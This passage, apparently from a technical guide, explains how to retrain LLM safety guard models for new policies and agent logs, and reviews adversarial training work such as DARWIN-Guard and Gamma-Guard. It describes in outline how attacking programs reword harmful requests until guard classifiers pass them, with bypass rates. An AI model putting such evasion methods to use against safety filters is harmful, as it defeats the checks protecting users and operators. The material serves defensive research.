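The two versions have nearly the same AUPRC on every test, so the mapping seems to have changed how readily the model flags a message much more than how it ranks messages. A company that needs both a strict and a lenient filter could probably train one model and use two thresholds. The F1 gap on the AEGIS test also depends on how the scoring counts the 148 ambiguous items among the test's 1,199.

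The chat template is the fixed wording and markers that surround the policy and the conversation. Ghosh and colleagues kept Llama Guard's template and replaced only the taxonomy and guidelines inside it. The model has already learned where to put its verdict in this template, so the training data can be used to teach the new policy. The input has to include the new policy text, because if it still lists the old policy while the labels follow the new one, training rewards the model for ignoring the policy.

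### Collecting examples on both sides of the boundary

A new domain often brings terms whose risk a general guard model can't recognise. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction that lenders apply to an asset's value to allow for risk, so someone who asks how to hide large haircuts is asking for help with misrepresentation. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) built training data around 2,646 technical terms from finance, medicine and law. The team took the terms from Wikipedia, filtered them with GPT-4o and had three annotators review the rest. GPT-4o then wrote harmful prompts for each term. The team made harmless prompts from the related Wikipedia articles, so a model trained on both kinds can't treat the term itself as the sign of harm.

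Three language models labelled the examples, and the team kept an example only if at least two chose the same category. But agreement between models doesn't guarantee that a label fits the policy. One example labelled harmful is a question about arbitrage betting, which, according to the accompanying explanation, "isn't always illegal". The home-repair company could use the same method with terms such as "flue" and "gas regulator", but a gas engineer should check a sample of the labels.

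Hard examples may also be sitting in data the company already has. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, looked for them in WildGuardMix with a guardrail that writes out its reasoning:

1. They ran the trained guardrail four times on each training example, with some randomness in the output.
2. They set aside the 85% of examples that it classified correctly all four times.
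3. They treated examples with two or three correct verdicts as lying near the decision boundary.
4. They added extra copies of these to the original training set and fine-tuned again.

An example that the guardrail gets wrong nearly every time may have a wrong label, so a person should check it before it goes back into training. The second round of training raised performance by about 0.5%, which is close to the variation between repeated evaluations. Reinforcement learning on the same hard examples lowered the overall score. Mining hard examples is therefore a late refinement that should come after correcting the label mapping.

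If the guard model gives a verdict token, the company can select messages for which that token's probability is near 0.5. This misses errors the model made with high confidence, which are common in poorly calibrated models, so reviewers should also look at those.

Sreedhar and colleagues also measured how much data their guardrails needed. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, on reasoning written by a larger model.

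| Training examples | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.746 |
| 1,000 | 0.780 |
| 2,500 | 0.828 |
| 5,000 | 0.840 |
| Full training set | 0.841 |

Training on one set of 500 examples for 50 passes instead of the usual five raised F1 to 0.828. The paper attributes this efficiency to reasoning, but its main comparison includes no model trained on 5,000 examples without reasoning, so training on verdicts alone might level off just as early. The curve still suggests that a company with 5,000 good labels would gain more from checking them than from buying 50,000 more of the same kind. A guard model might need even fewer examples if its old policy resembles the new one, although these runs can't show that.

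### Choosing which weights to train

| Method | What changes | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | Most freedom to learn a new format or policy | Needs the most memory and can alter any old behaviour |
| LoRA | Small matrices added to frozen weights | Cheap for large models, and removable | Can still change every verdict while attached |
| New head on a frozen guard model | A small classifier on the model's internal vector | Leaves the old verdicts exactly as they were | Can use only distinctions that the vector already contains |

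LoRA is a reasonable first choice for adapting a guard model with 7 or 8 billion parameters to a new policy. Ghosh and colleagues trained at rank 16 for three passes over the data, with a low learning rate of $10^{-6}$, on one machine with eight V100 GPUs.

A new head suits a company that wants to add a category without disturbing the existing ones. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard-NSFA*, tried this with Llama Guard 3. Their team at Ant Group wanted to detect threats to AI agents, such as stealing credentials or running destructive commands, which content-safety guard models were not designed for. They froze Llama Guard 3, took the vector $\mathbf{e}$ for the last token of the input, and trained a separate head for each of seven risk domains:

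$$\mathbf{h} = \text{ReLU}(\text{LayerNorm}(W_1\mathbf{e} + \mathbf{b}_1)), \qquad \mathbf{z} = W_2\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_2$$

The vector $\mathbf{h}$ has 64 entries, and $\mathbf{z}$ holds the two logits for "risk" and "no risk". The formula omits dropout, a random masking step used only in training. Since Llama Guard 3's vectors have 4,096 entries, each head has only about 262,000 weights.

Seventy-four language models wrote the training data, pairing each risky example with a harmless one of similar wording. The heads for user queries were also trained on examples from other risk domains as negatives, so that each would learn to detect its own type of risk rather than risk in general.

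The false positive rates below are calculated from the published scores and the numbers of risky and harmless examples.

| Test set | Model | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Llama Guard 3 | 52.5% | 2.3% | 67.7 |
| Queries | With new heads | 94.1% | 23.2% | 85.2 |
| Replies | Llama Guard 3 | 77.1% | 6.7% | 83.6 |
| Replies | With new heads | 94.0% | 8.5% | 92.4 |
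| Queries adapted from other benchmarks | Llama Guard 3 | 87.0% | 50.7% | 82.3 |
| Queries adapted from other benchmarks | With new heads | 97.3% | 64.0% | 85.3 |

The result on replies is convincing, because recall rose by 17 points while the false positive rate rose by less than two. On queries, the new heads caught far more threats but flagged almost a quarter of the harmless messages, ten times as many as before. The gain looks weakest on the adapted queries, the only ones that come from outside benchmarks. Flagging every message in that set would give an F1 of 80.5, and the version with new heads wrongly flags nearly two thirds of the harmless ones.

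Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be inflated because they built the taxonomy, the training data and two of the three test sets themselves. They did not test the same heads on a frozen general model, so their experiment doesn't show whether Llama Guard 3's safety training helped.

Results from their own smallest model suggest that freezing a guard model without first fine-tuning it on the new data can reduce accuracy. They fine-tuned a general Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters on the agent-security data, then froze it and trained heads. It caught 96.7% of the risky queries with a false positive rate of about 7.6%, beating the much larger Llama Guard 3 with new heads on both measures. Language coverage may explain part of the gap, since the tests span 133 languages and Llama Guard 3 officially supports eight. But agent threats were also largely new to Llama Guard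 3, so its frozen vectors may not have separated them well.

### Mixing in earlier data and resetting the threshold

Training only on new examples can erase what the guard model already does well. The usual precaution is to include some earlier data in every update. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) did this in *HarmAug* when they adapted two models to CipherChat, an attack that hides requests in a code. They had only 25 encoded pairs of requests and replies, so they drew each batch from both CipherChat and WildGuardMix, and trained with LoRA for 200 steps.

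One of the models, a small classifier with 435 million parameters, went from an AUPRC below 0.5 on CipherChat to one above 0.9, while its score on WildGuardMix stayed above 0.8. The other, Llama Guard 3, still performed poorly on the encoded messages after the same training. A large guard model evidently doesn't always adapt faster than a small classifier, though different settings might have suited Llama Guard 3 better, and 25 pairs in one encoding are a narrow test.

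ExpGuard's training set has a more even mix, with 19,907 examples from the three specialised domains and 36,746 from general sources. A company whose guard model has no public training data can use a public safety dataset instead, but it has to relabel that data under the new policy first. Otherwise the dataset's original labels will teach the model to flag the shed lock case again, while the company's new examples teach the model to allow it.

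The threshold comes last because every earlier step shifts the scores. The company can set it on harmless messages from real users, as described earlier, but added heads need an extra precaution. *SingGuard-NSFA* flags a query if any of its five query heads gives a score above 0.5, so the false alarms accumulate. If each head wrongly flagged 2% of harmless messages, and the errors were independent, the filter as a whole would flag

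$$1 - 0.98^5 \approx 9.6\%$$

To keep the total near 1%, each head would need a threshold that flags only about 0.2% of harmless messages. Since the heads' errors overlap in practice, the company should check the combined rate directly.

### UniGuard: the same harm in several formats

A guard model trained on single messages may have to judge an AI agent's log, which can run to thousands of tokens and contain tool calls, results and replies. A familiar harm may then appear in an unfamiliar format. Suppose the home-repair company's agent can look up customers. A user might ask for another customer's address outright, or work up to the request over several turns. In an agent's log, the first message might look harmless, and the leak might appear only when the agent sends the address to the wrong person.

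In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail on sets of aligned views, which are versions of the same safety case in different formats. They selected 1,000 cases from WildGuard, Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and ToxicChat, and had a language model write conversations, single-agent logs and multi-agent logs based on them. This produced 8,482 examples, 71% of them agent logs. The agent logs are almost evenly split between safe and unsafe, so the label can't be guessed from the format alone.

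The starting checkpoint was Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters, small enough for full fine-tuning. The team replaced the verdict tokens with a new classifier, which takes a weighted average of the model's final vectors for all the tokens. The training loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{contrastive}} + L_{\text{calibration}}$$

The classification part is the usual cross-entropy. The contrastive part pulls together the vectors of views that share a case and a label. For a view $i$ and a matching view $p$, it is

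$$-\log \frac{\exp(\mathbf{z}_i \cdot \mathbf{z}_p/\tau)}{\sum_a \exp(\mathbf{z}_i \cdot \mathbf{z}_a/\tau)}$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is a view's normalised vector, $\tau$ is a constant set to 0.07, and the sum covers the other views in the batch. The loss is small when the prompt about the address is closer to the matching agent log than to examples from other cases.

The calibration part compares the model's confidence on one view with the average probability that it gives the correct label on the matching views. If the confidence is 0.95 but that average is only 0.60, the penalty is $0.2 \times (0.35 - 0.05)^2 = 0.018$, where 0.05 is a tolerance. If the confidence is below the average by the same amount, the penalty is half as large, because operators can send uncertain cases to a person, while confident mistakes take effect without review.

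UniGuard was tested on three benchmarks whose formats differ from its training data. ATBench contains agent logs in an unfamiliar layout. PolicyGuardBench pairs agent logs with a written policy, and in DynaBench the model must decide whether an interaction breaks a rule given in the input.

| Test | Qwen3Guard 0.6B, F1 | Trained with the classification loss only, F1 | UniGuard, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
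| ATBench | 9.8 | 46.7 | 66.4 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 4.3 | 55.0 | 64.8 |
| DynaBench | 56.7 | 65.5 | 74.9 |

UniGuard gained 45 points on average over its starting checkpoint. About 32 of those points came from ordinary classification training on the same views with the new classifier, so a company could get most of the benefit without the extra loss terms. The agent logs were the most useful views. Leaving out the single-agent logs lowered F1 by about four points on both ATBench and PolicyGuardBench, while leaving out the user prompts changed every score by less than 0.3.

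The expected calibration error fell from an average of 43 to 8, on a scale of 0 to 100. This helped confidence thresholds carry over to the new formats. The threshold was set so that the model would decide at least 80% of development examples automatically and send the rest for review. On the three benchmarks, UniGuard still decided 73% to 78%. A version without the calibration loss decided only 34% to 42%, leaving most cases for manual review. Temperature scaling fitted on the development data left an average error of 18, which suggests this simple correction works less well when the format changes.

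It is unclear how much of the gain in F1 comes from better recognition of harm. Qwen3Guard's scores on ATBench and PolicyGuardBench are so low that it must have missed nearly all the unsafe logs. A filter that flags everything gets an F1 of 66.7 on a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, and UniGuard scores about that on both benchmarks. Pham and colleagues don't report precision or recall, which would show whether UniGuard distinguishes unsafe logs from safe ones well or mainly flags more logs.

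After training, F1 on the original tasks fell by an average of only 0.35 points across eight tests on prompts and replies. Six of those tests come from the same datasets as the 1,000 training cases, so the prompts and replies in the training set probably helped preserve performance, as earlier data usually does when mixed with new data.

Pham and colleagues claim only that UniGuard is robust to new formats, not to new kinds of harm, tools or policies, or to failures among several agents that their data doesn't cover. They also warn that synthetic logs may be simpler than real ones. All the UniGuard models, including the larger 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions, started from Qwen3Guard, so the results don't show whether a general Qwen3 model would have adapted equally well. A company adapting a guard model to agents should test it on its own logs, since each company's tools produce different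 logs.

### HarmAug: the guard model as a teacher

If the adapted guard model is too slow or large, the company can use it to label data for a smaller classifier. In HarmAug, Lee and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-large, a general encoder with 435 million parameters, using Llama Guard 3 as the teacher. They had a small language model write 100,000 harmful requests, and paired each with a refusal, a harmful reply and an empty reply. Llama Guard 3 labelled every pair, and the team added the labelled pairs to the WildGuardMix dataset.

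Half of the training loss measures how far the student's probabilities $q$ are from the teacher's probabilities $p$, and half is the cross-entropy with the label $c$:

$$L = 0.5\,D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) + 0.5\,L_{\text{CE}}(q, c)$$

The term $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. The student did best when the team rounded the teacher's probabilities to safe or unsafe labels.

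| Model | Parameters | Average AUPRC | AUPRC on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8B | 0.772 | 0.482 |
| DeBERTa, trained without generated requests | 435M | 0.796 | 0.684 |
| DeBERTa with HarmAug | 435M | 0.836 | 0.755 |

The student outscored its teacher even without the generated requests, partly because it was also trained on WildGuardMix's labels. Adding the requests helped most on OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat, which the student hadn't trained on, and slightly lowered AUPRC on WildGuardMix's test set. The finished classifier cost about a quarter as much to run as Llama Guard 3 and used 12% as much memory.

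A teacher model labels data according to its own policy, so Llama Guard would label the gas pipe question safe and the shed question unsafe, and a set of 100,000 generated examples would repeat both errors many times. The home-repair company should therefore adapt the large guard model first and check its labels on the categories that changed before using it to label data for the small one.

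## Adversarial training that starts from a guard model

The adaptation methods above use a training set collected in advance. An attacker can exploit whatever that set left out by rewording a harmful request until one version gets through. Qi and colleagues tested this attack on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, which flagged 98.2% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. An attacking program that could try up to 60 disguised versions of each request got 99.7% of the requests past Qwen3Guard, after 2.7 attempts on average.

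Adversarial training uses such a program to produce training data. Qi and colleagues trained their guardrail, DARWIN-Guard, this way, starting from a Qwen3Guard checkpoint.

### The training loop

Each round of DARWIN-Guard's training has six steps:

1. The attacking program takes a batch of harmful and harmless prompts whose labels are known.
2. It disguises a prompt and runs the current guardrail on the result. If the verdict is still correct, it tries another disguise, up to 20 times.
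3. It keeps the first version that gets a wrong verdict. If every attempt fails, it keeps the last version.
4. A separate language model checks that the disguised prompt still asks for the same thing and still deserves the same label. Prompts that fail this check drop out.
5. The guardrail trains on the disguised prompts and on their originals, with the same label for both.
6. The next round starts from the new weights.

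The loop collects both missed harms (harmful prompts judged "safe") and false alarms (harmless prompts judged "unsafe"). The home-repair company could feed it the question about window latches, labelled unsafe, and a question about draughty windows, labelled safe.

Because of the fallback in step 3, some training examples are prompts the guardrail already classifies correctly. Their share should grow as the guardrail improves. They add little to the loss and mainly help preserve the guardrail's existing behaviour.

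The check in step 4 matters because the disguised prompt keeps the original's label. If a disguise turned the latch question into a general question about home security, the label would still be "unsafe", and training on it would teach the guardrail to flag a harmless question.

Qi and colleagues trained the guardrail for 20 rounds, with 500 examples in each. Each round used 25 harmful and 225 harmless prompts, all in both an original and a disguised version. The harmful prompts came from WildJailbreak, a public training set, and the harmless ones from OR-Bench, whose prompts mostly look harmful but aren't. In total, the guardrail was trained on at most 500 different harmful requests.

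Training updated every weight, with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and one pass over each round's data. With 32 examples per batch, that is about 16 updates per round and 320 in total. This is very little training compared with the 1.19 million examples used to train Qwen3Guard. Meanwhile, the program's collection of disguises grew from 50 to 200, and the program learned from the guardrail's verdicts which disguises to combine.

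### The two-term loss

Write $x$ for an original prompt, $\tilde{x}$ for its disguised version, $y$ for their shared label and $G_\theta$ for the guardrail with weights $\theta$. DARWIN-Guard's loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{CE}}(G_\theta(\tilde{x}), y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{CE}}(G_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the batch, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the original prompts. Qi and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ throughout, so both versions count equally.

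The first term corrects the errors that the attacking program found. The second penalises the guardrail if it gets worse at the same prompts without a disguise. The probabilities in this example are invented:

| Prompt | Label | Original: probability of "unsafe" | Original: loss | Disguised: probability of "unsafe" | Disguised: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window latches | Unsafe | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.90 |
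| Draughty windows | Safe | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

The disguised versions account for about 92% of the total loss, so they dominate the first updates. Training could fix the false alarm on the draughty windows by lowering the guardrail's scores in general. If that lowered the original latch question's score from 0.82 to 0.50, its loss would rise from 0.20 to 0.69, and the second term would counteract the drop.

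The second loss term preserves Qwen3Guard's abilities only on the kinds of prompt in the batch. DARWIN-Guard's template is for judging the user's last message, so nothing in the loss preserves the ability to judge replies.

The textbook version of adversarial training is stricter. It trains on the worst disguise for each prompt:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\tilde{x} \in D(x)} L_{\text{CE}}(G_\theta(\tilde{x}), y)\Big]$$

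where $D(x)$ is the set of all disguises that keep the prompt's meaning. No program can search that whole set. DARWIN's program stops at the first disguise that flips the verdict, which saves computation but may yield examples that are only just on the wrong side of the threshold.

### Results on public benchmarks

DARWIN-Guard's average unsafe recall on nine benchmarks was 95.0%, compared with 84.7% for Qwen3Guard.

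| Benchmark | Qwen3Guard | DARWIN-Guard | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-Eval | 52.0% | 90.0% | 38.0 |
| JailbreakHub | 80.4% | 95.2% | 14.8 |
| Semantic Router | 74.8% | 87.6% | 12.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 91.6% | 99.4% | 7.8 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 84.2% | 91.9% | 7.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 84.8% | 91.8% | 7.0 |
| JBB-Behaviors | 98.0% | 100.0% | 2.0 |
| StrongREJECT | 98.4% | 99.7% | 1.3 |
| HarmBench | 98.2% | 99.0% | 0.8 |

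One benchmark, S-Eval, accounts for about two fifths of the gain. Without it, the averages would be 88.8% and 95.6%. The next largest gain is on JailbreakHub, a set of disguised prompts that real users wrote.

DARWIN-Guard's higher recall doesn't seem to come from flagging more prompts overall, because it also had the highest pass rate, or tied for it, on all eight sets of harmless prompts in the comparison. Six of those sets are an easy test, made up of ordinary exam and common-sense questions. The other two measure over-refusal. DARWIN-Guard passed 97.6% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, while YuFeng-XGuard passed 94.0%. On JBB-Benign, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, DARWIN-Guard passed only 80.0%, but YuFeng-XGuard passed 59.0%.

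Qwen3Guard's score of 84.7% may understate what it can do. Qi and colleagues ran it with a template that offers only "safe" and "unsafe", although its developers trained it to use "controversial" as well. In strict mode, its recall might have been higher.

All nine benchmarks are also public. When Young tested Qwen3Guard on newly written prompts, it flagged at most 36% of the harmful ones, far below its recall on public prompts. DARWIN-Guard's average benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of how well it would handle a company's own traffic.

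Qi and colleagues also trained four variants with the same attack budget and the same number of examples.

| Training | Average unsafe recall |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard without further training | 84.7% |
| One fixed set of disguised prompts | 89.6% |
| New prompts each round, from a fixed collection of 100 disguises | 90.3% |
| New prompts each round, from a fixed collection of 200 disguises | 92.5% |
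| Growing collection, without feedback from the current guardrail | 91.7% |
| Full DARWIN-Guard | 95.0% |

Training once on a fixed set of prompts, made by an attacker with all 200 disguises, produced 4.9 points of the 10.3-point improvement. Using the same 200 disguises to attack each new version of the guardrail added 2.9 points, and letting the collection of disguises grow in response to the guardrail added another 2.5. A company that can't run the full loop could get about half of the benefit by generating disguised prompts once.

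The smaller gaps in the table are uncertain because DARWIN-Guard's published settings list a single random seed and the comparison covers only recall. A variant may have gained or lost a point by flagging slightly more or fewer prompts.

### Results on held-out attack families

Benchmark prompts may contain the same kinds of disguise as the training data, so Qi and colleagues tested generalisation more directly by keeping several attack families out of both the attacker's collection and the guardrail's training. They defined these families by how the disguise works, not by its wording. They then applied 30 disguises from these families to harmful requests that were also new to the guardrail, removed near-duplicates of the training data, and ran every saved checkpoint on the same prompts.

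An early checkpoint, saved when the collection had 50 disguises, let 54% of these prompts through, while the final checkpoint let 26% through. The variant without feedback from the guardrail let 38% through, and a variant whose collection stayed at 50 disguises let 49% through.

This is better evidence of generalisation than the benchmark average, and it shows a lower level of protection. Letting 26% through means an unsafe recall of 74%, about 21 points below the average on the nine benchmarks. The test also has several limits:

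- The 54% belongs to an early DARWIN-Guard checkpoint and not to the untouched Qwen3Guard, so the drop doesn't measure the whole effect of the training.
- All of the test prompts are harmful. A guardrail that had learned to flag any unfamiliar style would also improve on them.
- Qi and colleagues held the families out of their own training only. Qwen3Guard may have met some of them earlier, and its training data isn't part of the check.
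- The prompts were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can react to the guardrail's verdicts.

An adaptive attacking program with 150 disguises succeeded against the early checkpoint 84% of the time. Adversarial training against one attacker may also give little protection against another. Two earlier projects had trained chat assistants against evolving attacks, but DARWIN's program still got harmful answers from their released models in 92% to 100% of cases. Qi and colleagues conclude that new disguises will keep exposing weaknesses and that the training has to continue.

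### Harmless prompts in disguise

DARWIN-Guard is trained on disguised harmless prompts as well as disguised harmful ones, so that it doesn't treat a disguise as a sign of harm. Qi and colleagues tested how much this helps.

| Training data | JBB-Benign pass rate | PIQA pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 80.0% | 98.8% |
| Harmless prompts included, but never disguised | 59.0% | 81.5% |
| No harmless prompts | 25.0% | 58.2% |

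The result in the bottom row is unsurprising, because a model trained only on "unsafe" labels can reach a low loss by flagging everything. The middle row is more informative, because that guardrail was also trained on harmless prompts. Leaving out only the disguised versions of those prompts raised the false positive rate on JBB-Benign from 20% to 41%.

The PIQA results are more worrying for the home-repair company. PIQA consists of undisguised, practical everyday questions, much like those the company's customers ask, yet the guardrail trained without disguised harmless prompts flagged 18.5% of them. One possible reason is that the test puts each question and its answer choices into a single message. A guardrail that had learned to flag unusual layouts might flag that format too.

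Unsafe recall went up in both ablations. A company that tracked only recall would have picked the guardrail that blocks three quarters of JBB-Benign.

DARWIN-Guard used nine harmless prompts for every harmful one. Qi and colleagues did not report results for other ratios, so a company with different traffic should tune the ratio.

### How much Qwen3Guard contributed

Qi and colleagues chose Qwen3Guard to give their training a strong starting point. All of their variants and ablations start from it, so the results show the effects of fresh disguises, a growing collection and harmless prompts, but not the effect of the starting checkpoint.

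The comparisons with other guard models don't show whether starting from a guard model helped. DARWIN-Guard beat YuFeng-XGuard by six points of average recall, but the two differ in their base models, training data, labels and output formats. The comparison with Qwen3Guard shows only what the extra training added to that checkpoint. To find out whether the starting point mattered, someone would have to put the general model Qwen3-8B through the same 20 rounds and see whether it also reaches 95.0%.

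Starting from Qwen3Guard may have helped. DARWIN-Guard's training contains at most 500 different harmful requests, and its template lists the same nine harm categories as Qwen3Guard's. In ordinary fine-tuning, starting from a guard model seems to help most when there are few harmful examples and the policy is similar to the one the guard model was trained on. Qwen3Guard could also already produce the output format, whereas a general model might need its first rounds to learn it.

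However, Qwen3Guard's initial advantage might mostly disappear after 20 rounds, because a general model would receive training examples chosen to correct its own errors. Qwen3Guard could even end up worse if its confident mistakes took longer to correct.

No published experiment appears to have run the same adversarial procedure from both a guard model and a general model. The closest ones each leave out part of it:

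- Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard and Llama 2 on the same ToxicChat data, but without an attacker.
- The WildGuard team trained four models on WildGuardTrain, which contains many disguised prompts. None of the four was a guard model, and the data was fixed.
- *Reflect-Guard* (2026) compares ways of training Llama Guard 3 on 1,000 examples. It varies what the model learns to write and always starts from the same guard model.

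In the WildGuard team's tests, filters trained from four general models had F1 scores between 84.2 and 85.5 on disguised prompts, so the choice among the four hardly mattered once the training data contained thousands of disguises. F1 varied more on replies to disguised prompts, from 64.9 for Gemma-7B to 72.6 for Tulu2, which already had instruction tuning. The starting checkpoint may therefore matter more for a reply filter than for a prompt filter. DARWIN-Guard was trained and tested only on prompts, so its results can't confirm or rule this out.

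*Reflect-Guard* trained the model to write a short reflection on the prompt before its verdict. This raised recall on disguised prompts by 7.6 points, to 92.1%, but worsened performance on plainly worded prompts. With the same starting checkpoint, changing the form of the training targets can shift results by amounts as large as many of the gains in the DARWIN-Guard table.

### Gamma-Guard: adapters on a frozen guard model

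DARWIN-Guard's training can change every weight of the guard model. *Gamma-Guard* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) freezes Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 and instead trains small added networks, called adapters, to cancel the effect of altered wording.

Lv and colleagues first traced where the errors arise. Altered texts already differed slightly from the originals in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. But when the researchers measured the probability of "unsafe" at each of Llama Guard's 32 layers, the probabilities for the two versions stayed close until the last five layers. They therefore placed the main adapter right after the embedding layer, before the difference could grow.

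If $x$ is the vector for a token, the adapter replaces it with

$$\tilde{x} = x + \gamma\, W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$$

In this formula, $\tilde{x}$ is the corrected vector, not a disguised prompt. The matrix $W_1$ compresses the 4,096 entries to 512, $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and $W_2$ expands the result back to 4,096. The number $\gamma$ controls the size of the correction. One adapter has about 4.2 million weights, less than 0.1% of the model. Other small modules adjust which tokens the model attends to, and a filter smooths the vectors in the first few layers.

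Training starts with $W_2 = 0$ and a small nonzero $\gamma$, so the guard model's verdicts don't change at first. If $\gamma$ were also zero, the adapter would never learn, because the gradient for $W_2$ is proportional to $\gamma$, and the gradient for $\gamma$ is proportional to the adapter's output, which is zero as long as $W_2$ is.

The training set had only 600 examples, half original texts and half altered ones. Lv and colleagues then tested 12 kinds of alteration on three datasets. The averages below are for Llama Guard 3 and were calculated from the published accuracy for each kind of alteration.

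| Dataset | Llama Guard 3, altered texts | With Gamma-Guard, altered texts | With Gamma-Guard, original texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 2.8% | 94.2% | 92% |
| XSTest | 2.0% | 92.3% | 92% |
| AdvBench | 22.2% | 86.8% | 92% |

The paper's text says the original guard models score 3% or less, but its own results show a higher score for Llama Guard 3 on AdvBench. Llama Guard 3's gain on that benchmark is about 65 points, not 90.

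Llama Guard 3 scored 100% on the original texts without the adapters, so the adapters lowered its score by eight points. The original score was perfect partly because the team accepted a label only if Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation service and a human reviewer agreed on it. This rule removed every text that Llama Guard 3 got wrong. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so the loss there means the adapted model missed 8% of the plainly worded requests that Llama Guard 3 had caught.

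In an ablation on BeaverTails, the embedding adapter without attention modules averaged about 66% accuracy across five kinds of altered text. Adding an attention module at every fifth layer raised this to about 97%, while accuracy on the original texts fell from 94% to 92%. Putting a module in every layer did not improve accuracy on the altered texts any further and lowered accuracy on the originals by another two points.

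These are large gains for 600 examples, but they are weak evidence that the guardrail would catch new disguises. The training examples came from the same three datasets as the tests and covered the same broad groups of alterations, and Lv and colleagues did not reserve any kind of alteration for testing only. They also don't report whether they attacked the finished guardrail again or reused texts made to fool the original model. If they reused the texts, an attacker who targets the finished guardrail could succeed much more often than the attacks in these tests did.

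Lv and colleagues did not add the same adapters to a general Llama model either. Their method may depend on starting from a guard model more than DARWIN's does, because the frozen model supplies the training target.

### Original scores or hard labels as targets

DARWIN-Guard trains on hard labels, which are 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. Gamma-Guard instead trains the adapted model to reproduce the frozen guard model's output. Its loss is

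$$L = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{adapted}} \,\|\, p_{\text{frozen}}\big) + 10^{-4}\,\gamma^2$$

where the first part is zero if the two models give every possible next token the same probability, and the second part keeps the correction small. The paper does not specify which version of an altered text the frozen model reads. It should be the original version, because the frozen model's output on the altered text is the mistake that training is supposed to correct.

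The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap between the verdict logits is $p - q$, where $p$ is the current probability of "unsafe" and $q$ is the target. On an original text, the target is the frozen model's own score, so $p = q$ at the start of training and the gradient is zero. On the disguised latch question, $p$ is 0.15 and $q$ is 0.82, so training raises the score toward the one the guard model gave the plain question.

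With hard labels, $q$ is 1 for both versions of the latch question. The original version scores 0.82, so its gradient is now −0.18, and training also changes the guardrail on plain text. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) found that training towards a guard model's own scores kept its recall on ordinary text at about 46% and its false positive rate at about 5%, while hard labels produced a different detector with a recall of about 84% and a false positive rate of about 14%. The paper did not compare the two at equal recall.

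The right training target depends on whether the company agrees with how the guard model classifies plain text. If it does, training towards the model's original scores preserves behaviour the company wants to keep and requires no new labels. But it also preserves the old policy. Llama Guard gave the question about moving a gas pipe a 0.02 probability of being unsafe, so a guardrail trained towards that score would learn to pass the question however it was disguised. A company with a new policy therefore needs hard labels, at least in the categories that changed. It could also adapt the guard model to the new policy first, freeze it, and use its scores as targets for the adversarial stage.

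### An adversarial pipeline that starts from a general model

Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, built their guardrail at Apple from Lite-Oute-1-300M-Instruct, a general model with 300 million parameters. Where DARWIN's program disguises existing prompts, this pipeline trains a second language model, the generator, to write new ones:

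1. The classifier trains on a cleaned mixture of WildGuard, ToxicChat and a third public dataset, SALAD-Bench.
2. The team computes its loss on every training example, discards the 20% with the highest loss as probable labelling errors, and keeps those of the rest whose loss is above average.
3. The generator, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, trains on these hard examples and writes 10,000 new prompts.
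4. The classifier trains again on the new prompts.

In a further stage, reinforcement learning rewards the generator for prompts on which the classifier has a high loss. These are the scores on ToxicChat:

| Training | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned public data | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| With prompts from the fine-tuned generator | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| With one round of reinforcement learning | 0.566 | 0.776 |
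| With two rounds of reinforcement learning | 0.470 | 0.694 |

On ToxicChat, the fine-tuned generator improved the classifier's ranking of prompts but lowered its F1, so the classifier probably needed a new threshold. F1 rose by two to four points on the other three test sets. Reinforcement learning then lowered both ToxicChat scores, and after two rounds the classifier ranked prompts worse there than before any adversarial training.

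It would be wrong to read this as evidence for starting from a guard model. DARWIN-Guard improved over 20 rounds and Ilin and colleagues' classifier stopped improving after one, but almost everything else differs too:

| | DARWIN-Guard | Gamma-Guard | Ilin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Qwen3Guard, 8B | Llama Guard 2 and 3, 8B | General model, 0.3B |
| Source of new examples | Disguised versions of existing prompts, new in each round | 300 altered texts, made once | New prompts from a trained generator |
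| Training target | Hard labels | The frozen guard model's output | Hard labels |
| Check on labels of new examples | Separate model compares each disguise with its original | Agreement of two models and a human reviewer in testing | Reward based only on the classifier's loss |
| Test on held-out attack families | Yes | No | No |

The team's choice of a small general model also rested on a doubtful comparison. They found that Mistral-7B did no better than the 300-million-parameter model. On WildGuard's test set, Mistral-7B had an F1 of 0.735 and the smaller model had 0.793. But the WildGuard team trained the same Mistral model on WildGuardTrain and reached 0.889, so the larger model may have needed different training settings.

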